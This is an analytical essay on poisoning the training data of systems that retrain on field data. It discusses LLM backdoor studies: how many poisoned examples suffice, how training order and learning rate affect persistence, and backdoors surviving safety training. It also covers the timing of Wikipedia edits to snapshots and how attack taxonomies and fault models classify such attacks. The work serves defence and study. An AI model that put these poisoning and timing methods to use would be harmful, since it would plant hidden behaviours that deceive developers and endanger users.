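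Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while writing normally otherwise, when trained on 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. With 250, it worked about equally well on the smallest and largest models, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

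Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. When they taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered much more. At the highest rate they tried, 20 poisoned examples were enough, compared with 90 at the lowest.

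If road-sign models behave the same way, retraining on all 10 million images would give the manufacturer little protection against 200 poisoned ones. But they may well behave differently. Souly and colleagues studied text, wrote the poisoned documents themselves and taught the models simple behaviours. An attacker who puts stickers on signs controls neither the labels nor the rest of the picture, and might need many more examples, as might an attacker teaching a more complicated behaviour. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

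For the running-mean detector, by contrast, the attacker's share of the traffic sets the limit, and extra honest traffic reduces the damage. The difference is probably that every honest point pulls the mean back against the attacker. Ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so they give a language model no evidence about what should follow it. The honest votes in the wag experiment probably did little for the same reason. A developer can therefore expect more data to help against attacks that shift a model's general behaviour, but shouldn't rely on it against backdoors.

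Even some backdoors are exceptions. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Rando and Tramèr, who poisoned data on people's preferences between answers to try to plant a backdoor that would work on any harmful request. The attack failed when they poisoned less than about 5% of the data.

### When clean data washes poison out

A model that keeps training on clean data may forget a backdoor. Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, followed by clean ones. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack almost never worked, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting the poison at the end worked well if there were at least 100 poisoned examples and the learning rate stayed constant. If the learning rate fell steadily during training, poison at the end had little effect because the model was hardly changing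 by then. Spreading the poison throughout the run worked best, and a developer who shuffles the data before full retraining spreads it in this way.

Backdoors planted earlier, during training on general text, faded more slowly. Souly and colleagues took a 6.9-billion-parameter model near the end of this stage, trained it on five batches of poisoned text, and then finished its normal schedule of 143,000 batches with clean text. The backdoor weakened quickly at first, then more and more slowly, and still worked some of the time at the end. Immediately after the poisoning, the model also sometimes switched language in response to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training soon stopped this, which made a tester less likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

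Training against the specific bad behaviour weakens a backdoor faster than training on general clean data. Training on about 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's German backdoor to below 30%. However, a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor won't know which examples to write. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors in a model from Anthropic's Claude family survived standard safety training, particularly when the model was larger. How long a backdoor lasts in a commercial model is still unknown.

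Fine-tuning has an advantage for the car manufacturer, because later clean batches may gradually remove what the model learned from the yellow squares. With full retraining, the manufacturer teaches each new model the squares again.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can also have the opposite effect. In an experiment similar to the road-sign example, they took a small network that already recognised handwritten digits and fine-tuned it on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the bottom right corner and the false label "7". The training data also included correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. Afterwards, the network classified almost all patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7s, but only 9.8% of the other patched digits.

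The researchers then repeated the training with 9,000 extra pictures of the digits 0 to 4, correctly labelled and without the patch. The network classified 60.5% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s, although the training data contained no patched examples of those digits. It almost never made this mistake without the patch. Adding 9,000 more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead reduced this error rate to 6.2%, so the increase didn't come simply from having more data.

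The likely explanation is that the original poisoned data was ambiguous. Every digit from 0 to 4 in it had both a patch and the label "7", so the network could learn either that the patch means 7 or that those digits now count as 7s. The clean pictures ruled out the second, so the network attached the label to the patch, which also works on other digits.

Language models showed a more dramatic version of the same effect. Clarke and colleagues told one copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. But when the training data also included 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Unlike the digit experiment,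 this one relies on language models' strange ability to pick up a habit from another copy of the same model through seemingly unrelated data.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical model of the effect. If P is the number of poisoned examples and C the number of closely matching clean ones, the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

1 / [1 + 1,500/P + 1,500/(50 + C)].

The constants are illustrative. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the strength is 0.03, and with 100,000 clean examples it rises to 0.76. But with only 100 poisoned examples, it stays below 0.07 however much clean data the developer adds. In the experiments, too, Qwen learned the backdoor only after about 500 poisoned examples.

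The clean data must also resemble the poison. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German replies disappeared. A car manufacturer's archive contains plenty of suitable clean data, because most road signs have no stickers. The effect would matter most if the automatic labeller had mislabelled stop signs with squares on them, since thousands of ordinary, correctly labelled stop signs would then contrast with them. In the clean-label version, the squares are on correctly labelled speed-limit signs, so signs with and without squares have the same label and there is no contrast.

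These results are consistent with the evidence that clean training removes backdoors, because Clarke and colleagues mixed the clean and poisoned examples in one training run, whereas Souly and colleagues used clean examples afterwards. The danger is therefore greater with full retraining, or with fine-tuning that mixes in old data. A manufacturer might train a trial model on a new batch, find nothing wrong, add the batch to its archive and get a backdoor from the next full retraining. Nobody has shown this happening with field data, and apart from the digit classifier, the experiments used two small language models. Still, the results are a good reason to test a new batch together with the data it will join.

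### Knowing when the data will be collected

An attacker who knows when a developer will collect data needs to keep false data in place for much less time. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with Wikipedia, whose periodic snapshots are a common source of training text. The snapshot program copied articles in order of their ID numbers, so an attacker could predict when it would reach a particular article and edit that article just beforehand. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism on the English Wikipedia, but the false text has to last only a few minutes to be copied. It then stays in the snapshot even after volunteers correct the article.

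Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, so that an attacker would have to keep a false edit in place throughout the snapshot. Or it could hold each copy for longer than moderators usually take to correct a false edit, and apply their corrections before publishing it. Neither remedy would fully solve the problem, because moderators take longer to notice changes to obscure articles and to articles in less active languages.

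Timing matters for sensor data too. If the attacker that Kravchik and colleagues studied had not known when the water plant's detector would retrain, they would have had to inject false readings repeatedly and would have been more likely to be noticed. Similarly, if a car manufacturer collects pictures of road signs only during a known two-week campaign, an attacker's stickers on the signs need to stay up for only that long. But if the manufacturer picks recordings at random from the whole year, the stickers must survive months of weather and road maintenance to have the same effect.

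An online learning system is always collecting data, so the attacker doesn't need to discover a collection date. The attacker also gets quick feedback. Someone with fake accounts on a recommender that updates every few minutes can try something, see whether the recommendations change and adjust the attack the same afternoon. An attacker who puts yellow squares on road signs in March can't find out whether they worked until the new model is released in November.

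## Where attack taxonomies place poisoning of retrained systems

Someone who puts yellow squares on road signs in March can poison a model that is trained on images of those signs in September. Catalogues of attacks on AI systems classify this case differently because some sort attacks by what the attacker changes, and others by the stage of the product's life cycle, the attacker's technique or the asset under attack. Companies use these catalogues as checklists, so the choice of catalogue can affect which defences they consider and whom they put in charge of them.

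### Causative and exploratory attacks

In 2006, Marco Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley proposed classifying attacks by whether they influence learning, regardless of when in the life cycle they occur. A causative attack changes what a system learns by influencing its training data, while an exploratory attack probes or fools the model without changing what it learns. OWASP still gives "causative attacks" as another name for data poisoning.

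The yellow squares are causative, and so is a fake click on ByteDance's recommender, although the click takes effect much sooner. Evasion is exploratory.

The European telecommunications standards body ETSI (2025) similarly divides attacks by whether the attacker tries to make a model do, learn or reveal the wrong thing. Poisoning belongs under "learn" and evasion under "do". ETSI notes that a backdoor lets the attacker carry out evasion reliably later. The road-sign attack therefore falls under "learn" when the manufacturer trains on the squares and under "do" when a car encounters one in January.

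Neither division helps the manufacturer decide who should prevent the attack. Breaking into the training database and using stickers are both causative attacks, but locking the database does not prevent the use of stickers.

### Training stage or deployment stage

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attacker strikes, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive models, such as classifiers and detectors, they use two stages. Poisoning happens during training, and evasion during deployment, when the model is already trained.

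Vassilev and colleagues' own example of the industrial detector is hard to fit into this division, because the attacker falsifies a sensor while the current detector is operating. They describe this as happening "at training time", which is true only if the training stage includes collecting data for the next version. The detector is then in both stages at once, since this month's version is deployed while next month's is in training, and a system that learns online is always in both.

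They come close to acknowledging this when they discuss Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal, and note that attackers made their poisoned samples after the first release and counted on later updates. But they also say that poisoning is difficult to mount in the real world because it requires control over the training process. That seems too strong for field data, since the people who reported spam to Gmail as legitimate controlled only some of the data Google might use to train its filter, not how Google trained it.

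The taxonomy's categories for attacker capabilities fit the road-sign case much better. Vassilev and colleagues list control of the training data, the model, the source code or the "testing data" (the inputs a model receives in use), and the ability to query the model. They also record whether the attacker controls the labels. The road-sign attacker controls some training data and some testing data but no labels, which makes this a clean-label backdoor, whatever stage the product is in. Vassilev and colleagues say that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and testing data. However, "training data control" covers both breaking into a data centre and putting stickers on road signs.

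The attacker's goal can also be hard to classify. Vassilev and colleagues classify the attack on the industrial detector as availability poisoning, a general degradation that developers can usually detect by monitoring standard accuracy measures. But the attacker at the water plant wants the detector to work normally until the tank overflows, which is closer to what Vassilev and colleagues call an integrity violation. An operator who relied on accuracy measures would probably miss this attack.

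For generative AI, the same document discusses data poisoning in its section on supply chain attacks. That placement suits text collected from other people's websites, but it suits the votes about wags less well because they would come from the product's own users. A company that reviewed only its suppliers would not check those votes.

### Development-time threats

OWASP classifies data poisoning as a development-time threat, a category that covers attacks on the engineering environment and the supply chain. But its list of poisoning methods includes "manipulating data entry in operation", such as using fake accounts to post positive reviews so that a shop recommends a product more often. An attacker can therefore carry out a development-time threat entirely through a live system.

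According to OWASP's guide, if a developer continuously trains a model on data collected at runtime, some of the training data is in the runtime environment and needs protection there. OWASP also advises developers to divide sensitive data between separate areas with restricted access, and lists the operational environment as one of them.

Many of OWASP's controls protect data that the developer already holds. They include encryption, access limits, staff screening, and hashes, which are digital fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed. None of these would stop the attack with yellow square stickers, because the sticker is already in the recording when the car sends it. A hash would correctly confirm that the recording has not changed since then.

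A more relevant control is what OWASP calls train data distortion, in which the developer blurs untrusted data or adds noise to it so that the model is less likely to learn a trigger. OWASP points out that an attacker who can reach the data after this step can put the poison back. If the engineering environment isn't secure, distortion works only against poison that came from outside it, through a supplier or from data collected in use. The yellow squares are this kind of poison, but a square big enough for a passing camera to capture might well survive some blurring.

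OWASP also suggests adding clean training data to outweigh the poisoned data, but the experiments by Souly and colleagues give little reason to rely on this against backdoors.

### Techniques

*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue that the US non-profit research organisation MITRE keeps up to date, sorts attacks by technique and groups the techniques under tactics, the attacker's immediate aims. It lists poisoning under more than one tactic, both as a way to prepare an attack and as a way to keep a foothold in a system, since poisoned data can remain after a password is changed.

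MITRE has recently changed its account of how attackers poison training data. In an older version of its entry *Poison Training Data*, the attacker either compromises the supply chain or gains access to the system and then alters the data. Someone who poisons field data from a public road does neither. A company that tested itself against this version could have found its suppliers and network secure and concluded that it was safe from poisoning, without considering field data.

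In the July 2026 version, now called "Training Data Poisoning", MITRE writes that attackers may also "manipulate feedback and data-collection processes", which covers false votes and altered road signs. MITRE notes that the bad behaviour may persist after the poisoned data is no longer accessible. The entry still ends with the same two routes, access to the training pipeline and the supply chain, so a hurried reader could miss the change. Elsewhere in the catalogue, MITRE counts access to the physical environment where a developer collects data as a form of access to the model, which fits the roadside attacker well.

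### Assets

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025) defines a threat as a harmful action by a threat agent against an asset. In poisoning, which is a form of information corruption, the asset is the training data. ETSI says this applies equally to the data used to train the first model and the data used to retrain it after deployment, and that developers should handle the retraining data as carefully as the original data.

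ETSI then follows the damage through life-cycle stages much like the five moments. An attacker can alter data while someone is collecting, storing, processing or transferring it, and ETSI mentions manipulated sensor input. Training turns a compromised dataset into a compromised model, which can't cause harm until someone deploys it. ETSI's list of people who matter to a system's security includes "outsiders", meaning anyone who can influence the system's inputs at any stage, even through incidental access. ETSI also notes that one person can have several roles, as when a customer supplies training data.

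ETSI isn't entirely consistent about the stage at which poisoning occurs. In its problem statement on securing AI, ETSI (2025) divides the life cycle into nine stages and finds threats to data integrity in several of them, including acquisition, curation, training and updates. But ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) puts its advice on poisoning in a chapter on "training attacks".

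ISO/IEC (2026) published the newest scheme, the international standard ISO/IEC 27090, on October 14, 2026. It offers guidance on threats to AI systems throughout their life cycle. According to IsecT's guide to the standard, *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), it gives about a page of advice on each threat, including data poisoning. An annex maps attacks to both life cycle stages and assets, so the standard doesn't have to choose between the two. OWASP lists several controls against poisoning as not yet covered by ISO/IEC standards, and the new standard may have filled some of those gaps.

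### The road signs in each scheme

The table applies each scheme to the yellow squares, assuming that the manufacturer labels the signs correctly.

| Scheme | Category | Moment that decides it | Controls it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causative or exploratory | Causative | Training, when the squares change what the model learns | None in particular |
| Vassilev and colleagues, by stage | Poisoning | Training, if that includes collecting the data | Cleaning the training data, training methods that resist poison |
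| Vassilev and colleagues, by capability | Clean-label backdoor | None: it depends on what the attacker controls | Searching for triggers, inspecting the finished model |
| OWASP | Data poisoning, a development-time threat | Training, even if the act takes place in operation | Securing the development environment, checking data quality, distorting untrusted data |
| MITRE | Training data poisoning | Act, when the attacker manipulates data collection | Securing the training pipeline, the suppliers and the collection process |
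| ETSI | Corruption of training data | None: it depends on the asset | Treating retraining data as carefully as the original |
| *ISO/IEC 27090* | Data poisoning | None alone: it maps attacks to both stage and asset | Ordinary information security, plus measures specific to poisoning |

None of these schemes uses intake to decide the category, although intake was the manufacturer's last easy chance to keep the squares out. ETSI gives it the most attention, treating data acquisition and curation as stages with their own integrity problems.

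### What a team could miss

A team that relied on one list could miss useful controls on another, even if it followed the links between them. OWASP's entry on data poisoning links to the section on targeted poisoning in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy. OWASP counts backdoors as targeted poisoning, but Vassilev and colleagues use the term for attacks on a few particular inputs and discuss backdoors separately. Someone who followed the link to find out about the yellow squares would read about access controls, data cleaning and records of where data came from. Trigger reconstruction, in which the developer searches a trained model for a pattern that reliably changes its answers, is in the next section and isn't among OWASP's own controls for data poisoning.

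OWASP suggests keeping data collected during operation in a separate area. Vassilev and colleagues recommend protecting training data in general terms, but they don't suggest this separation in their sections on poisoning predictive models.

The manufacturer could also give the problem to the wrong people. Suppose it divides OWASP's guide by chapter, giving development-time threats to its engineers and threats to the live product to its operations staff. Data poisoning then goes to the engineers, who secure the training database. The operations staff, who could spot altered signs or, at a shop, block fake accounts, never see the entry. This risk follows from how OWASP arranges the list. It isn't a documented failure, and a careful reader of the whole entry would avoid it.

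If a sticker on a road sign fools a car, the operations staff would probably record it as evasion, since the attacker altered an input to a deployed model. They would have the sticker removed and close the case. Unless someone also checks the training store for recordings of that sign, the next model may learn from them. In Vassilev and colleagues' scheme, the sticker needs two entries, one at the deployment stage and one at the training stage. The training entry is easy to forget because the car's mistake has already been explained.

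It is also unclear who is responsible for accidental poisoning. OWASP regards false data that nobody planted as outside the scope of security, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude design flaws that cause failures without an attacker. According to IsecT, the new international standard also largely disregards accidents. ETSI, however, says that data can be poisoned by accident as well as by malice. The user votes that helped to make GPT-4o flatter people would therefore be a security team's concern under ETSI's definition but not under the others. Under any of these definitions, the people who maintain the training data would have had to deal with those votes.

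### The asset or the moment of the act

Sorting attacks by asset seems the best way to decide who is responsible. A manufacturer can name someone to look after its training data without first settling whether its product is in development or in use, a question that has no clear answer for an online learner. The same person can deal with stickers, stolen passwords and honest mistakes, and would have a reason to keep a clean copy of the data because, as ETSI points out, the effect of malicious examples is extremely difficult to undo without substantial retraining.

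The main objection is that in March there was no asset to attack. The sign belongs to the town, the recording doesn't exist until a car drives past, and the attacker never touches anything the manufacturer owns. ETSI avoids this problem by counting manipulated sensor input as an attack on data during collection, but "corruption of training data" then covers both stickers on a sign and a break-in at the database, which need quite different defences.

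Sorting by when the act happened separates the two. It draws attention to the people who might have noticed something at the time, such as drivers, road crews and the manufacturer's fleet staff. It also helps afterwards, because a manufacturer that learns the squares went up in March can start with recordings made since then instead of searching its whole archive.

But the time of the attack is a poor basis for assigning responsibility. The manufacturer doesn't control public roads and may never find out when the attack began. Some attacks, such as the gradual one on the water plant's detector or a campaign of false votes on a chatbot's answers, don't happen at a single moment.

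A manufacturer can use the attacked asset to decide who is responsible, and use when and where the attacker acts to choose the defences. In the yellow squares example, the data team would be responsible for checking recordings before training, and the fleet staff would have to tell that team about every altered sign they find, including those that no car misread.

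## Development fault, operational attack, or both

After the crash in January, the manufacturer has to find out which defect caused it and how that defect got into the car. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary for such an inquiry. Its definitions cover both accidents and attacks, which reliability and security specialists had mostly studied separately. The paper appeared two years before the first known poisoning attack, so applying it to retrained models takes some interpretation.

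### How a fault leads to a failure

Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as an event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault in this sense may be a defect inside the system or a cause outside it.

In the road-sign example, the fault in the car's parameters lies dormant while the car encounters only ordinary signs. In January the car classifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, which is an error. The error leads to a failure only if nothing else, such as the car's map, corrects it. Avižienis and colleagues call an input that activates a dormant fault an activation pattern, and a backdoor's trigger is an activation pattern that the attacker has chosen.

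The chain can continue after a failure. A component's failure causes a fault in the system that contains it, and a whole system's failure causes a fault in other systems that rely on it. According to Avižienis and colleagues, faults can also spread this way when someone creates or modifies a system. This applies to the manufacturer's training pipeline, which is itself a system whose job is to deliver sound models to the cars.

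| System | Fault | Error | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pipeline | Squares on road signs, and no check that would catch them | Recordings of the squares in the training store | In November, it delivers a model that misreads signs |
| Car | Parameters that tie squares to speed limits | The car registers a stop sign as a speed-limit sign | In January, the car doesn't stop |

### Phase, boundary and intent

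Avižienis and colleagues classify faults by eight distinctions, such as hardware or software and permanent or temporary. Of the 256 possible combinations, they consider 31 likely. Phase, boundary and intent matter most for poisoning.

The phase is the part of the system's life in which the fault arises. According to *Threats to dependability*, the University of Pisa's lecture slides on the taxonomy, development faults arise while people are building a system or maintaining it after release, and operational faults arise while it is delivering its service. The boundary distinction separates internal faults, which originate inside the system, from external faults, which originate outside it and enter through interaction or interference.

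A malicious fault is one that somebody introduces to cause harm. Other human-made faults are either mistakes, which people make without noticing, or bad decisions, which they make on purpose without seeing the consequences. Both kinds can result from the incompetence of a person or a whole organisation. Avižienis and colleagues call a malicious external fault an attack.

In all 31 of the taxonomy's combinations, development faults are internal, so it has no ready-made class for a defect that arises during development because of something a stranger did on a public road. Its list of influences on development includes developers, their tools, their production and test facilities, and the physical world "with its natural phenomena", but users and intruders appear only in the list for the use phase. A company that trains on fleet recordings has, in effect, added the public to its development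 environment. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) comes closer to covering this situation because it counts data collection among the stages at which accidental or intentional faults can enter a learned component.

Avižienis and colleagues expected that people might identify more combinations, but poisoning may not need a new one. They treat an ordinary software attack as two faults. If an intruder's script exploits a programming flaw, running the script is an external, malicious, operational fault, and the flaw is an internal, nonmalicious development fault. They call the flaw a vulnerability and hold that an external fault can't harm a system without one. In the road-sign case, the squares would be the external fault and the missing check at intake would be the vulnerability.

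### Modification during use

Avižienis and colleagues define maintenance as every modification made during the use phase, not just repairs, and conclude that "maintenance is a development process". On this view, the September training run is development, even though the cars have been on the road for years.

Avižienis and colleagues, however, class configuration faults (wrong settings) as operational even when they arise during maintenance, if the system is running. Their example is installing a new software version on a network server. In an earlier paper, *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell say that such faults can have design causes, interaction causes or both. The taxonomy thus gives a clear answer for batch retraining, which happens offline, but not for online learning, where the system changes while delivering its service.

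IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has a rule for modifications. The standard first appeared in 1998 and is the basis for industry-specific standards, according to the university text *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026). It covers a system's whole life, from hazard analysis to operation and modification, and grades safety functions on four safety integrity levels. Carmakers have their own standards, but the general rule shows how safety engineers think about change.

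The 61508 Association (2023) explains in a guide for assessors that, under the rule for software, nobody may change software in use without an authorised request stating the reasons for the change and the hazards it may affect. Engineers then analyse the change's impact. If the change affects safety, the team must return to an appropriate earlier phase of the safety lifecycle. It also has to plan the modification, name competent staff, test the result and record everything.

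How far back the team goes depends on the impact analysis. *So What's an Impact Analysis*, from the safety consultancy exida, advises finding the earliest phase the change applies to. If the manufacturer sees the new recordings as more data of the same kind, it may go back only as far as training and testing. But if its engineers never considered that strangers could influence what the model learns, they should go back to the hazard analysis.

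IEC (1997), an early draft of the standard's first part, required the impact analysis to include enough hazard analysis to settle this question. It also warned against assuming that tests written for the original installation remain valid. That warning applies to the road-sign case, where the test set may also contain yellow squares.

The rule is hard to apply to online learning. If every parameter change counts as a modification, a recommender that updates every few minutes would need hundreds of authorised requests a day. But if learning is part of what the approved product does, no update needs a request, however much the model changes.

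### The case for a development fault

A training run produced the harmful parameters. No model associated yellow squares with speed limits before September. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) likewise lists poor training data as a source of faults in AI systems. But the parameters can be traced to the recordings, and the recordings to the sticker. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* describes "fault" as a concept that "serves to stop recursion", and the cause that people name depends on their viewpoint. It is reasonable for an engineer who has to repair the model to name the parameters as the cause, and for the police to name the sticker.

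The developer controlled that training run in the sense that it owned the computers, chose the data and approved the result. It did not control what strangers put in front of its cars, and its staff could look at only a tiny fraction of the recordings. But it still had partial control over the data, because it chose to train on recordings it couldn't fully inspect. Avižienis and colleagues point out that weak protection can result from a deliberate decision to save money or make a system easier to use, and they count that decision as a development fault.

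The main objection to making developers responsible for preventing development faults is that it hides the need for monitoring in use. In March, only people on the road could have noticed the squares. If the manufacturer thinks the problem belongs entirely to development, it has little reason to look for new squares after the November release, when they could trigger the backdoor. There is some evidence for concentrating effort on development. *Dependability and its Threats*, a set of slides by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, reports that operators' mistakes can often be traced to development faults. But that finding concerns nonmalicious faults, and an attacker looks for whatever the developers missed.

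### The case for an operational attack

*Someone acted with hostile intent.* This matters to a security team because an attacker who fails may try something else. Microsoft's *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019) puts failures caused by an active adversary in a separate category. However, nobody could tell the motive from the model's parameters. If a shopkeeper had put up the squares to advertise a sale, the model could be just as dangerous, and the engineers would repair it in the same way.

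*The target was a system in use.* The cars were in use in March, but the attacker's target was a model that didn't exist yet. One could reply that the system in use includes the upload link and the training store as well as the cars. That is reasonable, but it counts the manufacturer's development equipment as part of the target, which concedes a good deal to those who call the poisoning a development fault.

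*The attacker used only ordinary inputs.* This is the weakest premise, because it excuses the manufacturer's missing checks on the grounds that there was no breach to prevent. A company that trains on whatever its cars see knows that strangers can influence the data. Avižienis and colleagues count omissions, or failures to do what should have been done, as human-made faults. It is harder to decide how much checking the manufacturer should have done, since there are plenty of harmless stickers on road signs.

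### The case for both

*The hostile act and the harmful parameters are separate faults.* They need separate remedies, because neither taking the squares off the signs nor replacing the model corrects both faults. The best objection comes from Avižienis and colleagues' definition of a single fault as the result of one adverse physical event or one harmful human action. If the engineers did nothing wrong, the only harmful action was the one in March, and answering "both" counts it twice.

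The objection is much weaker once we specify which system each label describes. The training pipeline was in daily use when the recordings of the squares arrived, so for the pipeline this was an operational attack. The next version of the driving model was still under development, so for that version the result was a development fault. Both labels can apply because they describe different systems. This is not unique to poisoning. A faulty programming tool can also introduce defects into the products built with it, and engineers usually just call those development faults.

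*The operational act becomes a development fault at intake or training.* At intake, the recordings become an error in the pipeline, which the data team can still fix by deleting them. The model acquires a fault only at training, after which deleting the recordings is no longer enough. The manufacturer needs to know both dates, but intake is the better time to hand over responsibility because deletion still works. In online learning, there may be no time for a handover.

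The practical objection to "both" is that neither the fleet staff nor the data team may deal with the problem, since each could truthfully say that the other was responsible too. The fleet staff could assume that the data team filters out bad recordings, while the data team assumes that the fleet staff would have reported anything suspicious.

### Six hard cases

The table applies each answer to six cases. The "both" column uses the strict version, in which a hostile act against a product in use becomes a development fault later.

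| Case | Development fault | Operational attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fleet records staged road signs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Users coordinate their votes on a chatbot's answers | Yes | If they mean harm | If they mean harm |
| An attacker feeds false data to a device that adapts itself, with no release | Only if the design is at fault | Yes | Only if the design is at fault |
| A prankster alters signs, unaware that cars learn from them | Yes | Not on the later model | No |
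| An insider edits field data after intake | Yes | No | No |
| Honest field data is unrepresentative | Yes | No | No |

All three answers fit the staged signs, but the coordinated votes come close to distinguishing between them. Avižienis and colleagues define intruders as malicious entities that try to exceed their authority, but the voters are allowed to press the button and may be sincere. Fans who organise to make a chatbot praise their favourite singer probably don't think they are harming it, although the provider may not want the result. Only the development-fault answer applies whatever the voters' motives. However, the provider can see which accounts voted and when, so its operations staff are much better placed to notice a campaign than a carmaker's are to notice stickers.

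The self-adapting device is the hardest case to classify as a development fault. An attacker who gradually shifts the running-mean detector changes its parameters during operation, and the developer starts no training run. Avižienis and colleagues say that maintenance, unlike a system's own recovery from faults, involves an external agent, such as a repairer or someone reloading the software remotely. No such agent takes part here, so calling the change maintenance is also awkward.

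The developer designed the detector to learn without supervision. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023) warns that a system that keeps learning after deployment may mislabel new data and get worse. If the developer could have limited how far the detector may drift but didn't, the design is a development fault and "both" applies. If the limits were sensible and the attacker got around them, "operational attack" seems the fairer description.

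The answers differ in how they treat intent. Suppose a student puts squares on signs as a prank to confuse passing cars and doesn't know that the manufacturer trains on the recordings. The student is attacking the model in the cars that day, but the damage to the next version is an accident. Strictly speaking, this isn't poisoning, because the student didn't mean to influence the training data. The manufacturer still has the same bad recordings and needs the same checks as it would after deliberate poisoning. Someone defending the "both" answer here would have to drop the word "hostile" and say that any outside act can become a development fault.

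The insider, an employee who relabels recordings in the training store, clearly has hostile intent but doesn't touch a car or use its cameras. Avižienis and colleagues include developers with malicious objectives among the influences on development, and they class the defects such people plant, such as Trojan horses and trapdoors, as malicious development faults. They also count corrupt insiders as intruders into systems in use, and the training pipeline that the employee attacks is in use. But fleet staff can't detect the relabeling by watching the roads, so the company needs access controls and a record of who changed what.

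Honest but unrepresentative data involves no hostile act. If most of a fleet drives in dry, sunny towns, a model retrained on its recordings may get worse at reading signs covered in snow. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a nonmalicious development fault, caused by either a mistake or an organisation's lack of competence. They think a board of inquiry or a court may be needed to decide whether incompetence was to blame, though a fault in the engineering sense need not be a defect in law.

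Development fault is therefore the best default label. It fits five of the six cases without extra assumptions, and it doesn't depend on motives, which a data team can rarely discover. But it is little help in finding an attacker, and it doesn't work when a device trains itself.

### Who has to act

Calling poisoning a development fault, an operational attack, or both affects who must list the hazard that the model will learn something dangerous from field data, who must control it, and who must reopen the safety case (the written argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe enough to use). The table shows how a company would probably divide these duties if it took each answer literally.

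| Answer | Lists the hazard | Controls it | Reopens the safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development fault | Safety engineers | Data and training teams | Safety engineers, at each retraining |
| Operational attack | Security team | Fleet or platform staff | Security team, when it discovers an attack |
| Both | Safety engineers, with hostile causes from the security team | Data team, using reports from fleet or platform staff | Safety engineers, at each retraining and after any report of suspicious data |

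The operational-attack row is the most dangerous for a backdoor. Under it, the September retraining could pass as routine because nobody has reported an attack, and the crash might be the first sign of one. Under the development-fault row, the manufacturer would review its safety case in September but might do nothing when a driver reports yellow squares in December, because no retraining is under way. The "both" row covers each of these events if the company names one person to make sure that the reports arrive and that someone acts on them. The head of the data team is the obvious choice because the team already checks the recordings.

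Calling poisoning an attack also affects how much a safety standard helps. In *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft third edition of IEC 61508 that it circulated for a vote, IEC states that the series sets binding requirements on malevolent action only in the hazard and risk analysis phase, and it refers readers to security standards for the rest. A text of the draft from the British standards body BSI also leaves out the precautions needed to keep unauthorised people from damaging a safety system. Under these rules, safety engineers would have to consider hostile data when they list hazards, but would have to look elsewhere for ways to control it. Engineers also disagree about whether a deliberately planted fault counts as a systematic failure, the kind that careful development is supposed to prevent.

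Whether IEC 61508 suits a learned model at all is a separate question. Analog Devices, in *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, interprets the 2010 edition as advising against AI above the lowest of the four safety integrity levels. The draft third edition divides AI software into classes and applies directly to class I, but it applies to class II only with extra requirements from another document.

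Several researchers want to replace the occasional review of a safety case with continuous upkeep. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that certifying a snapshot of a system before deployment suits learning systems poorly. It proposes linking each safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions behind that evidence, so that experience in use can strengthen, challenge or invalidate the claim. For example, the manufacturer might claim that its training data contains no unexplained markings that correlate with one type of sign. A report of yellow squares would challenge that claim at once, even if no car had misread a sign.

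*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do part of this with software. The method attaches tags to the steps of the safety argument and expresses each piece of evidence as a measurement or a logical formula. After a change, an engineer can run a query that highlights the evidence that no longer holds. The paper's example is a driverless factory vehicle that uses a camera for emergency braking. The method would help the manufacturer only if someone had already written down the right assumption about the training data.

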